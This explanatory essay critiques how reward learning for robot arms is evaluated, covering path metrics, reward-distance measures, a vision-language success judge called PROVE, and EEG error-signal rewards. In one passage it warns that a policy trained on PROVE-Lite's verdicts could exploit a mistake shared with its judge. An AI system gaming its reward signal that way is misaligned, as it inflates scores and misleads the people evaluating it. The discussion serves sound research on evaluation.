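The success rate is the share of rollouts that pass the success check, so it does not measure how the robot behaved along the way. In their survey of manipulation safety, Kim and colleagues warn against reading task success as evidence of safe execution, because unsafe behaviour can persist in runs that count as successes.

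The collision rate is the share of rollouts in which the robot, or what it carries, touches an obstacle. It depends on which contacts the experimenters log. If they log only the gripper's contacts, they miss cases where a can it is carrying scrapes a bottle. The rate also excludes near misses.

Clearance does show them, but it is a minimum over the whole run, so an arm that comes within 9 cm for an instant gets the same value as one that stays there for ten seconds. Averaging clearance over rollouts can also mislead. A policy that leaves 1 cm in half its runs and 23 cm in the other half averages 12 cm, yet half its runs are closer than the 10 cm a person wants. An arm that never picks up the can may also have high clearance. A better summary is the share of all rollouts that deliver the can and stay at least 10 cm from every obstacle.

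### Comparing a path with a reference path

Path efficiency and path deviation both compare a rollout with the reference path, which the experimenters have defined as ideal:

$$\text{efficiency}=\frac{L_{\text{ref}}}{L},\qquad \text{deviation}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-x_i^{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}$$

L is the length of the path the can took, and L_ref is the length of the reference path. To measure the deviation, a program marks n points along the can's path. x_i is the can's position at point i, and x_i^ref is the matching point on the reference path.

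Efficiency doesn't depend on where the path went. A run that stops halfway also scores well, because half a path is short, so experimenters should either count failed runs as zero or leave them out, and report which they did. Deviation measures how far the path was from the reference but not on which side, so a path 5 cm closer to the bottle than the reference scores the same as one 5 cm further away. It also depends on how the program matches points on the two paths. If it matches them by time, an arm that follows the reference exactly but more slowly gets a poor score.

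### Return, and return as a fraction of what was possible

If experimenters know the intended reward, as with a scripted teacher or a benchmark, they can add it up over each rollout. This return reflects trade-offs that the separate measures miss, such as how much extra path length is worth accepting for more clearance. It also omits anything the reward omits.

A return of −95 means little on its own, so researchers compare it with the return of a policy trained directly on the known reward. The simplest comparison divides the first return by the second. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on people's ratings of simulated robots and then trained policies on those models. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward, these policies earned 1,011 on average under the benchmark's own reward. Policies trained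 directly on that reward earned 2,540, so the ratio is 0.40.

On Reacher, where a small arm has to touch a target, all the returns are negative. Policies trained on the benchmark's reward earned −3.46. One way of training the reward model led to −23.26 and another to −30.58. Dividing by −3.46 gives 6.7 and 8.8, so the worse result has the higher ratio. Subtracting a baseline solves this:

$$\text{normalised return}=\frac{J(\pi)-J_0}{J^{*}-J_0}$$

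J(π) is the average return of the policy under test, J* is that of the policy trained on the known reward, and J_0 is that of a random policy. If a random policy on Reacher earned −45 (an invented figure), the normalised returns would be 0.52 and 0.35, which would be in the right order.

Normalised return can exceed 1, as RAPL's early lead over the true reward showed. A low value does not prove that reward learning failed, because the people who rated the Hopper videos may have preferred something other than what the benchmark's formula rewards.

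### Two paths and one person

Suppose, with invented numbers, that path A is 60 cm long and leaves 3 cm of clearance, while path B is 75 cm long and leaves 12 cm. The person wants at least 10 cm of clearance. Both paths deliver the can without touching anything, and the deviation between them is 10 cm. The person's reward subtracts 1 point for each centimetre travelled and 5 points for each centimetre of clearance below 10 cm. A random policy earns −175.

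| Measure | Path A | Path B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Yes | Yes | Tie |
| Collisions | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Clearance | 3 cm | 12 cm | B |
| Efficiency, with A as reference | 1.0 | 0.8 | A |
| Efficiency, with B as reference | 1.25 | 1.0 | A |
| Deviation from A | 0 cm | 10 cm | A |
| Deviation from B | 10 cm | 0 cm | B |
| Return under the person's reward | −95 | −75 | B |
| Normalised return | 0.80 | 1.0 | B |

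A ranks first on efficiency even when the experimenters have declared B ideal, because a path shorter than the reference scores above 1. Capping the score at 1 would only produce a tie. Scoring the distance from 1 in either direction would put B ahead of A, but any other 75 cm path would match B's score, including one that wastes 15 cm on a loop and then brushes past the bottle.

B scores better on deviation only if B is the reference path, so that result reflects the experimenters' earlier choice of reference. B has the higher return because each missing centimetre of clearance is penalised by 5 points. If the penalty were 2 points, A would earn −74 and beat B by one point. Clearance is the only measure in the table on which B scores better without a reference path or a weight, but a path three metres long would also score well on it.

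Experiments with other tasks show the same conflict between matching a preference and scoring well. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, Muslimani and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of drives labelled to favour a timid style. The resulting drivers collided less, left the track less and attempted fewer overtakes than drivers trained on the default reward, but they finished in significantly worse positions. An evaluation based only on finishing position would have rated them as worse drivers. However, the researchers labelled the pairs using indicators such as collisions, so the experiment shows that the learned reward produced the intended style but doesn't test whether anybody wanted that style.

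### Checking the reward's ranking against a person's

All these measures require a trained policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that judging a reward by the policy it produces can mislead. The policy may perform badly because the learning algorithm failed to optimise a good reward, or it may perform well under a bad reward until the environment changes, for example when somebody blocks the robot's usual route.

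Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a check that needs no training. A person compares pairs of rollouts, a program computes the return of each rollout under the reward, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two orderings agree:

$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs ordered the same way by the person and the reward, and Q is the number ordered in opposite ways. X_0 is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y_0 is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete reversal. If there are no ties, a coefficient of 0.67 means that the reward's order matches the person's on five pairs out of six.

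The example in the paper has that value. A reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes one time in ten averages 4, so the reward ranks that driver above a parked car, while most people would put the parked car first. The other five comparisons match people's preferences.

A third path for the can, C, is 90 cm long because of a pointless loop and, like A, leaves 3 cm of clearance. It scores −125 under the person's reward, so the person ranks B first, then A, then C. One learned reward gives points only for clearance, and another gives points only for length. On A and B alone, both have a coefficient of 1. With C included, the clearance reward orders two pairs correctly and ties A with C, so its coefficient is 2/√6, or 0.82. The length reward orders one pair correctly and two incorrectly, so its coefficient is −0.33.

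The coefficient is therefore only as informative as the rollouts being compared. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting qualitatively different behaviour, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their small grid world, the coefficients from 12 rollouts correlated highly with those from 1,200, but an arm moving among obstacles can go wrong in many more ways. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the coefficient unchanged. Potential-based shaping also leaves it unchanged in the infinite-horizon setting that Muslimani and colleagues analyse, as long as the rollouts in each pair start from the same distribution of states. The coefficient also ignores how much better one rollout is than another. A reward that subtracts 3 points per missing centimetre and one that subtracts 50 rank A, B and C identically, though they would lead to different choices about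 a two-metre detour.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between rewards. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners saw two rewards at a time and picked the one that better reflected an expert's ranking of 12 rollouts. Without the coefficient, 65% of their picks were the reward that trained better policies, and with it, 93% were. Their workload scores fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 7. However, the expert's ranking was based on the task's own score, which counts the steps on which the agent was not hungry. The same score determined which reward had trained the better policies. The study therefore shows that the coefficient is easier to use than two formulas, but not how well it works with a real person's inconsistent preferences.

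The 2026 follow-up by Muslimani and colleagues used 148 comparisons made by one of the researchers and had 11 practitioners tune eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Policies trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time for the six practitioners who saw the coefficient and 20% for the five who did not. The difference is statistically significant on a one-sided test, but the groups are tiny. The control group's standard error was also 20 percentage points, which would result if one person's reward always worked and the other four never did.

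They also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. Anyone who does this has to compute the coefficient on new pairs, because a high value on the training pairs shows only that the training worked.

### Distances between rewards

When experimenters know the true reward, they can compare a learned reward with it directly. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work well, because doubling a reward changes every number in it and no behaviour. Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which first removes any potential-based shaping:

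$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here s is the state before action a, and s′ the state after it. The capital letters are states and actions drawn independently at random, and 𝔼 averages over them. A shaping bonus enters the first term and the averages with opposite signs, so it cancels. The program then computes the correlation ρ between the two cleaned rewards over a sample of transitions, and the distance is

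$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance between two reward functions is 0 when their rewards, with shaping removed, rise and fall in exact proportion, about 0.71 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are opposites. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that EPIC does not change with scale, shift or shaping, none of which affects the best policy.

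Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret. If a robot follows the best policy for reward R_B when the person's reward is R_A, its regret is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

‖R_A‖₂ is the typical size of the reward, and K is at least 1 and grows if the sampled transitions differ from those the robot meets. The limit is loose. With rewards of about 1 in size and γ = 0.99, the returns of any two policies can differ by at most about 200. Even in the best case of K = 1, the formula gives a regret limit of 200 at a distance of 0.125, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.97. For most learned rewards, the limit will be too high to rule anything out, so the distance is more useful for ranking candidates.

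EPIC ranks rewards fairly accurately, but it is not the most accurate distance available. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778, while their own distance, which accounts for how the environment responds to actions, reached 0.856. They also object that EPIC's limit on regret depends on the size of the reward and not on the gap between the best and worst policies, which determines whether a given loss is large or small.

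EPIC's random draws also include transitions that cannot happen, such as a can moving from the left edge of the table to the right edge in an instant. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC therefore evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate.

Estimates of the distance between rewards can also be far off in continuous environments. On Reacher, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, when the distance should be 0. They estimated 1.38 for an unrelated random reward and 1.71 for the opposite of the true reward. These estimates rank the three rewards correctly, but they can't be used to set a threshold for "close enough".

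When a reward model is learned from real people's preferences, there is usually no true reward to compare it with. Gleave and colleagues suggest training reward models by different methods or on different data and grouping them by similarity, since a larger group is more likely to be correct. That reasoning fails if all the data share a confound, such as the one between clearance and length.

### Asking people

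Blind pairwise choice is the most direct test. Judges watch videos of two rollouts, one from each policy, that start from the same arrangement. Without knowing which policy is which, they pick the robot they would rather have beside them. The experimenter randomises which video appears on the left. The result is easy to interpret, for example that judges chose the policy trained on feedback 70% of the time.

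The number of judges matters more than the total number of choices they make. Suppose 20 judges make 10 choices each, and 140 of the 200 choices favour one policy. Treating the choices as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 76%. But if each judge has a firm preference and repeats it, there are only 20 independent answers, 14 of them in favour, and the interval is 48% to 86%.

Rating scales can also show whether a rollout was acceptable at all, and Kharyal and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found rating easier than choosing. But one person may rate a rollout "good" that another would rate "neutral", and people adjust their standards as they go. Someone who has just watched ten clumsy runs may rate a mediocre one highly. Showing every judge the same few videos at the start and again at the end reveals this drift.

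The NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire used in both of Muslimani and colleagues' studies, has six questions on topics including mental demand, effort and frustration. It can show that working beside a robot or using a particular method of giving feedback is tiring, but not whether the can took the right path. Trust questionnaires are more relevant to whether the behaviour matches what people want, though in Bhat and colleagues' experiments people trusted a robot with a good fixed default about as much as one that adapted to them personally.

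The judges should include the people whose feedback trained the policy. If the claim is that a robot arm learned what one user wants, only that user can confirm it, because strangers' ratings would measure how widely the user's preferences are shared. If the claim extends to people in general, outsiders are needed too. A useful design has each participant choose blindly between a policy trained on their own feedback and one trained on somebody else's. If people favour their own, the feedback captured individual preferences. If they like both equally and prefer both to a policy trained without feedback, it probably captured preferences most people share, and one policy would do for everyone.

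### A program in place of human judges

Watching thousands of rollouts takes a long time, so most experiments rely on the simulator's success checks. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often those checks agree with people. One policy was run on 65 basic household actions in RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchens, with 100 rollouts per action. A human annotator judged all 6,500 rollouts and marked 3,762 as successes and 2,738 as failures.

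The simulator's checks agreed with the annotator on 69.09% of rollouts. Each check tests only part of the task. One passed a mug lying on its side under the coffee dispenser, because the mug was near enough and the gripper had moved away. Another passed a robot that raised the heat when it was supposed to lower it, because the knob was still within the low range.

Lyu and colleagues' alternative, PROVE (Predict-to-Specify, Observe-to-Verify), uses a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. The model writes up to four conditions for success from the instruction alone. It then revises them using images of the starting scene and the target object, which removes conditions such as closing a cabinet door that was open to begin with. Next, an image generator draws what the finished scene might look like, and the model uses the drawing to make the conditions more precise, for instance by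 requiring that an object be fully inside the cabinet. With the conditions now fixed, the model checks them against 18 real images, taken by three cameras at six moments in the last second of the run.

| Evaluator | Failures it accepted | Successes it rejected | Agreement with the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's success checks | 22.32% | 37.16% | 69.09% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, judging directly | 14.50% | 13.42% | 86.12% |
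| PROVE, conditions from the instruction only | 17.02% | 17.81% | 82.52% |
| PROVE, with the starting scene and object | 18.01% | 7.81% | 87.89% |
| PROVE, complete | 5.84% | 1.22% | 96.83% |
| PROVE, also given the drawing while judging | 13.26% | 6.91% | 90.42% |

As the last row shows, PROVE withholds the drawing at the end because it depicts only one acceptable outcome. A judge who compares the real scene with the drawing may reject other outcomes that are just as good.

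The comparison with GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, is uneven because that model received only the instruction and the final images. The annotator and PROVE also had the starting scene, which is needed to tell whether a knob went up or down. Running PROVE's whole procedure on GPT-6.1 Sol raised its agreement to 96.88%, but some of that gain must come from the extra images rather than the order of the steps.

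PROVE's 96.83% is also slightly above the 95.4% agreement between the annotator and a second person on 1,000 of the rollouts. This may be because PROVE applies a standard close to that of the first annotator, who followed a fixed rubric, and not because it judges better than a person.

### When the success check changes the winner

Lyu and colleagues then ran four other published policies from the same starting scenes.

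| Policy | Success by the simulator's checks (rank) | Success by PROVE (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Awomo-0.5I | 86.75% (1) | 46.29% (1) |
| RLDX-1 | 69.98% (2) | 40.11% (4) |
| PRTS | 66.08% (3) | 43.91% (2) |
| GR00T N1.5 | 53.06% (4) | 41.12% (3) |

The simulator's checks and PROVE disagreed on 8,677 rollouts. People who saw neither verdict reviewed all of them and agreed with PROVE 95.42% of the time. RLDX-1's fall below PRTS therefore looks real, but its one-point gap to GR00T N1.5 is small enough to be due to chance.

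The checks overstated the success of these four policies by 12 to 40 points, but understated the success of the policy in the main test. The error rates in the earlier table imply that the checks passed about 46% of that policy's rollouts, while the annotator passed 58%. Because the direction of the error depends on the policy, no fixed correction can make the checks accurate for all of them.

An unreliable check does more harm when it is also the reward. PROVE takes about ten seconds per rollout, so Lyu and colleagues trained a smaller model, PROVE-Lite, on its verdicts. This model agrees with people 91.20% of the time and takes 0.27 seconds. It outputs a verdict S, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a completion score C between 0 and 1 that depends on the state of each condition. The reward at the end of a run is

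$$R=0.8\,S+0.2\,C$$

If the robot leaves a door slightly ajar, S is 0 and C is 0.7, so it scores 0.14, compared with 0 for leaving the door wide open.

One pretrained policy received further training on 15 actions. It succeeded 50.17% of the time beforehand, 52.00% after training on the simulator's checks, 54.58% with PROVE-Lite's verdict alone and 56.58% with the graded reward. This order fits the idea that a more accurate success signal trains a better policy. But PROVE judged these test runs, and PROVE-Lite was trained on PROVE's verdicts, so a policy that learned to exploit a mistake common to both would have scored higher. Only human judges could rule that out.

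### What a judge of the final state cannot see

PROVE looks only at the last second of a run, so it would give paths A and B the same verdict.

It might even pass a run that knocks the bottle over, because its prompt allows only conditions essential to the instruction, and "put the can on the mark" does not mention the bottle. "Human-aligned" in the paper's title therefore refers to agreement about whether the robot completed the instruction, which is narrower than the watcher's preference.

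For the can, an experimenter could use a judge like PROVE to assess the end of the run and measure the rest separately. In simulation, this takes little extra work because the program already has every object's position at every step and can compute the clearance exactly. The person watching still has to judge whether 12 cm feels comfortable.

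## A case examined: training a simulated arm with decoded brain signals

If a program could detect a watcher's unease in brain activity, it might signal that unease to a robot without the watcher saying or pressing anything. Kim and colleagues, at Korea University, tried this with the simulated arm that carries the red can past obstacles, basing part of the arm's reward on decoded brain signals. They report that the resulting policies performed about as well as policies trained on a dense reward, which they take as support for human-aligned reinforcement learning.

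### Detecting that someone noticed an error

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the combined electrical activity of many brain cells through electrodes on the scalp. The error-related potential (ErrP) is a fairly regular change in the EEG within about half a second of an error. To see it clearly, researchers average many recordings made after errors and subtract the average of many made after correct actions. The difference typically dips about 200 milliseconds after the event, rises at about 300 and dips again at about 400. Neuroscientists believe the ErrP comes mainly from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that helps monitor whether actions are going well.

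When a robot learns from each action, a program has to determine from one short recording, rather than an average of many, whether the person reacted. This is hard because blinks and unrelated brain activity often produce larger signals than the response does.

Kim and colleagues took all their brain signals from Ehrlich and Cheng (2018), *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials*. In that study, people sat in front of a NAO, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall. A white square appeared to the left, to the right or above, and the person pressed the matching arrow key. The robot then turned its head towards the square or deliberately in a wrong direction. The turn took 130 milliseconds, and 200 milliseconds after it ended, a green or red frame around the square showed whether the turn was correct. Each person produced about 325 recordings of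 correct turns and 159 of wrong ones. Ehrlich and Cheng recorded 13 people and analysed 11, after excluding one for corrupted data and one for taking medication. Kim and colleagues count 12 and don't explain the difference.

The decoder is EEGNet, a small neural network made for EEG. It takes a two-second window of the recording, aligned to the start of the robot's movement and sampled 256 times a second at each electrode. Its first layers learn which rhythms matter, then later ones which combinations of electrodes do. It outputs p, the probability that the window contains an ErrP. For each participant, Kim and colleagues trained a decoder only on the other participants' recordings, to test whether it works for a new person without calibration. They then left it unchanged while the arm learned.

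Kim and colleagues report accuracies of 70% to 90% for most participants, and only slightly above chance for some. These figures may overstate how well the decoder detects errors. About two thirds of the recordings follow correct turns, so a decoder that always answered "no error" would be right 67% of the time, and they don't say whether they corrected for this. The two-second window also includes the coloured frame, which appeared about 330 milliseconds after the head began to turn. The decoder may therefore have partly learned the brain's response to a red frame, which doesn't appear when an arm carries a can.

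### From a probability to a reward

The brain-derived reward at step t is

$$r_t^{\text{ErrP}} = 1 - p_t$$

If the decoder gives an ErrP a 20% probability, the reward is 0.8, and at 90% it is 0.1. Kim and colleagues combine this with the sparse reward, but their first paper doesn't give the formula. In a later paper, they add the two, with a weight on the brain signal. If they did the same in the first, the default weight of 0.1 would reduce those rewards to 0.08 and 0.01.

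The learning algorithm is Soft Actor-Critic. It stores every step and its reward, then trains on random batches of these stored steps, so it can use each brain-derived reward many times. It also gives the policy a bonus for varying its actions, so the arm keeps exploring. Kim and colleagues chose it partly because they expected it to tolerate noisy feedback.

Kim and colleagues trained 60 policies on brain signals, using recordings from 12 participants and five random seeds for each participant. Each policy trained for 150,000 steps. At regular intervals, the researchers ran five test rollouts and scored them the same way regardless of which reward was used in training.

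### Is a success rate of 0.39 comparable to 0.54?

These are the averages for the last third of training, with the spread that Kim and colleagues give after each:

| Reward | Success rate | Path efficiency | Path deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.60 ± 0.29 | 0.52 ± 0.17 |
| Dense | 0.54 ± 0.45 | 0.74 ± 0.24 | 0.43 ± 0.07 |
| Brain signals plus sparse | 0.39 ± 0.39 | 0.59 ± 0.21 | 0.45 ± 0.10 |

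Brain-signal policies clearly delivered the can more often than sparse-reward policies, which never delivered it in this phase. Brain-signal policies failed 61% of the time and dense-reward policies 46%. That difference could be due to chance, but the result doesn't show that the two perform equally well.

How many runs would it take to tell? If the spreads are standard deviations between independent runs, the number needed in each condition is

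$$n=\frac{(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2\,(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}{\delta^2}=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.45^2+0.39^2)}{0.15^2}\approx 124$$

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations and δ is the gap of 0.15. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real.

The experiment had at most 60 runs with brain signals, and they are not fully independent because each person's recordings were used in five runs. The dense reward uses no recordings, and it isn't clear whether Kim and colleagues trained five policies on it or sixty. With 60 independent runs in each condition, the chance of detecting a gap of this size would be about 50%, and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly zero to a 30-point advantage for the dense reward. With only five dense-reward runs, the interval would be wide enough to include a large advantage for either reward.

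A claim of comparable performance should start with a margin, such as "no more than 10 points worse". The observed shortfall of 15 points already exceeds that margin. If the two rewards truly performed equally well, showing that the shortfall is no more than 10 points would take about 220 runs per condition with these spreads, using the usual one-sided 5% test.

The dense-reward success rate averaged 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.45, close to the maximum of about 0.50 for a quantity between 0 and 1 with that average. Most of the dense-reward tests must therefore have been nearly all successes or nearly all failures. Training seems to have worked well in some runs and hardly at all in others, so a few lucky seeds could change the average a lot.

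### The shape of the path

Policies trained on brain signals took paths no more efficient than those of sparse-reward policies. An efficiency of 0.59 means a path about 1.7 times as long as the ideal one, compared with about 1.35 times for the dense reward. Kim and colleagues reply that the aim was to follow the user's preferences, not to find the shortest path. But they measure efficiency against the ideal path they also use to measure deviation, not against the shortest path, and they treat a small deviation from the ideal path as a sign of alignment. If that path already keeps a comfortable distance from the obstacles, a preference for staying clear of them can't explain the extra 70% in length.

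The deviation of 0.45 is lower than the sparse reward's 0.52 and close to the dense reward's 0.43. Kim and colleagues don't give the unit. If it is metres, the can was typically 45 centimetres off the ideal path, and a deviation that large is of little use for judging whether the can stayed ten centimetres from the bottle.

The shape of the path also hardly changed during training. In the first third, the brain-signal policies had an efficiency of 0.59 and a deviation of 0.48. Their success rate rose from 0.02 to 0.39, but efficiency was the same at the end and deviation fell by only 0.03. The arm learned to finish the task, but these numbers show little sign that it gradually learned a preferred route.

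Kim and colleagues don't report the arm's clearance, although a preference for clearance is their reason for using brain signals. They count collisions towards the return but don't report them separately.

### Whose intent the arm matched

The participants whose signals trained this arm never saw it. They had watched a NAO turn its head several years earlier. Kim and colleagues state that they replayed EEG from an existing dataset, but other parts of the paper make this easy to forget. An illustration shows a person in an EEG cap watching an arm, and the text describes "real-time feedback". Kim and colleagues also suggest that results varied between participants partly because of "subject-specific task engagement", although the participants' only task was to press arrow keys in front of a NAO.

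The errors also differed in kind. Everyone would agree that a head has moved the wrong way if it turns left after someone presses the right arrow, but some people wouldn't mind an arm carrying a can three centimetres from a bottle. Ehrlich and Cheng leave open whether their findings extend to actions that are not plainly right or wrong, or whose correctness depends on the person's interpretation, so the findings may not apply to a preference for clearance.

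The experimenters compared every policy with the same expert path, whichever participant's recordings had trained it, so the scoring didn't involve participants' preferences either. If one participant would have wanted a wide detour and another a quick delivery, the score could not have shown it. At most, the results show that the arm moved closer to a path the experimenters had chosen.

### Which recording went with which action

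A program that uses old brain recordings as feedback on a new arm needs a rule for choosing which recording to play back. The program should choose one made when someone noticed an error if the arm has just swung the can towards the bottle, and one made when there was no error if the step was harmless.

Kim and colleagues write that they fed "time-aligned epochs" (the two-second windows) to the decoder through a buffer that imitates a live stream. They don't explain what they aligned the epochs to. The thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, describes the procedure in the same words. The follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, adds only that the epochs arrive sequentially. Ehrlich and Cheng's paper describes the original recordings but predates the simulated arm. None of the four texts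 explains how the researchers matched a recorded epoch to a simulated action. The researchers could settle this by describing the rule or publishing the code that applied it.

Each person supplied about 484 usable recordings of the robot, but each policy trained for 150,000 steps, so some kind of reuse was unavoidable. If every step used one recording, each recording would be used about 310 times.

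If a matching rule existed, a program must have labelled some of the arm's actions as errors, perhaps by measuring the distance to an obstacle or to the expert path. The recordings would then have determined only how often the decoder got those labels wrong. This would still be a useful test, because real EEG produces more realistic noise than randomly flipping the labels does, but the arm would have learned the programmer's idea of an error. If the program used the expert path, the brain-derived reward would be a noisy copy of the dense reward, and one would expect its success rate to be somewhat below the dense reward's.

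Suppose instead that there was no matching. About 33% of recordings follow an error, so a decoder that is right 80% of the time would report an error about 40% of the time, whatever the arm did. The average reward would be 0.60 per step, whether the arm was near the bottle or far from it. At a weight of 0.1, that adds about 60 points to every episode. The feedback would then act as a noisy constant bonus that could not favour any route, and any improvement would have to be a side effect.

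A rise in success from zero to 39% makes it less likely that the signals were entirely unmatched, but doesn't rule it out, because the arm can eventually learn this kind of task from a sparse reward alone. Training on feedback shuffled across episodes would distinguish the two cases, but Kim and colleagues report no such control.

### What an imperfect decoder passes on

If the signals were matched, even a poor decoder could help. Assume that the decoder makes hard decisions, outputting p = 1 for an error and p = 0 otherwise, and that it is right with probability a after both good and bad actions. A good action then earns a reward of 1 with probability a, and a bad action earns 1 only when the decoder makes a mistake, with probability 1 − a. The average gap is

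$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid\text{good}]-\mathbb{E}[r\mid\text{bad}]=a-(1-a)=2a-1$$

The gap is 0.8 at 90% accuracy, 0.4 at 70%, and zero at 50%. To compare two actions with the same certainty, a learner needs about nine times as many decisions at 70% accuracy as at 90%, because the gap is half as large and the individual decisions are noisier.

Real decoders rarely make both kinds of mistake equally often, so the gap is the share of errors the decoder catches, plus the share of correct actions it recognises, minus 1. Ehrlich and Cheng's results show how much this imbalance matters. They also ran a version of their task with a cursor on a screen instead of the robot's head, and tested decoders from each version on the other. The last row shows a decoder that always answers "no error".

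| Decoder | Errors caught | Correct actions recognised | Accuracy | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on the cursor | 87.3% | 92.2% | 90.6% | 0.80 |
| Trained and tested on the robot | 66.1% | 70.6% | 69.0% | 0.37 |
| Trained on the cursor, tested on the robot | 34.9% | 86.4% | 68.3% | 0.21 |
| Always answers "no error" | 0% | 100% | 67% | 0 |

The last three decoders have almost the same accuracy but differ greatly in their usefulness for training the arm. Kim and colleagues found that learning still worked for participants with weak decoders. The formula explains how that could happen, but they would need to report the two shares separately to show that it did. Their decoder also outputs probabilities rather than hard decisions, so the actual gap depends on how confident it was.

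Ehrlich and Cheng advise against using a decoder on a new task without recalibrating it, even for the same person. In the replay, the decoder only processed recordings of the head-turning task, so this concern did not apply. It would apply if someone wore an EEG cap while watching the arm. However, Xu and colleagues report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Human Feedback* that a decoder trained on people watching one game worked on another without retraining.

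A short recording from each new user might also help. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2026) used fNIRS, which measures brain activity with near-infrared light, to predict how well an agent was performing. Adding a small amount of a new person's data raised the models' average F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, by 17% for two-class models and 41% for multi-class models. Kim and colleagues want to avoid calibrating for each person because it makes a system harder to deploy, but the improvement may justify a few minutes of calibration.

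### The November 2025 follow-up

In the follow-up, the researchers centred the brain-derived reward and gave an explicit formula for adding it to the sparse reward:

$$r_{\text{total}}(t)=r_{\text{env}}(t)+\alpha\,(0.5-p_t)$$

The arm now gets a positive reward when the decoder rates an error as unlikely, a negative reward when it rates one as likely, and zero when it favours neither. Because the episodes have a fixed length, centring the reward shouldn't change which policy is best. The researchers also trained for 250,000 steps instead of 150,000 and tried five values of the weight α.

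| Condition | Success rate | Path efficiency | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 0.64 ± 0.24 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 0.65 ± 0.24 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| α = 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 0.69 ± 0.24 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| α = 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 0.77 ± 0.25 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 0.73 ± 0.27 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

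With the sparse reward, the arm now succeeds 22% of the time. Longer training is the obvious explanation, though other settings may have changed too. The arm may therefore have failed completely with this reward in the first paper only because 150,000 steps were too few.

The best brain-signal condition also differs from the sparse reward by 15 points, this time scoring higher. By the same formula, detecting that gap would take about 121 runs per condition. The researchers picked the best of five weights after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the advantage. They then repeated the training at that weight with all 12 participants' decoders, using five seeds for each, and describe faster learning for nearly all participants. This is better evidence, but they present it as learning curves without final success rates.

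The researchers' table doesn't support their conclusion that small to moderate weights consistently reduce collisions. Collisions are below the sparse reward's 2.54 at only two of the five weights, 0.3 and 0.5, and the spreads are several times larger than any of the differences. The arm also succeeded least often at 0.5. The researchers suggest that strong feedback made it cautious, but it may have had fewer chances to hit anything if it seldom got as far as carrying the can past the bottle.

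The best weight also differed between the two papers. In the first, the highest weight, 0.7, did best, and 0.1 gave limited progress. In the follow-up, 0.1 was among the better weights, and performance declined from 0.4 upwards. The researchers attribute the decline to amplified noise in the brain signals, which is plausible but should have affected the first experiment as well. They don't discuss the reversal. With so much variation between runs, chance could account for much of it, and the two results together give little guidance for choosing a weight for a new task.

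### A robot that learned from live brain signals

The Korea University experiments did not close the loop between the robot's movements and the person's brain signals, but researchers in Bremen had done so eight years earlier. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017), people taught a robot arm what their hand gestures meant. The person had a direction in mind (left, right or forward) and made a gesture in front of a hand-tracking sensor, and the arm moved. If it went the wrong way, the person's brain produced an ErrP, the program detected it, and the arm became less likely to respond to that gesture in the same way.

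The program was a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning with one action per episode. For each gesture, it estimated the reward of each movement, added a bonus for movements whose estimates were still uncertain, and chose the movement with the highest total. While people interacted with the arm, the program's only reward came from ErrPs. It received 1 if the decoder found no ErrP in either of two overlapping time windows, and 0 otherwise. Checking both windows made the program less likely to be rewarded for a mistake.

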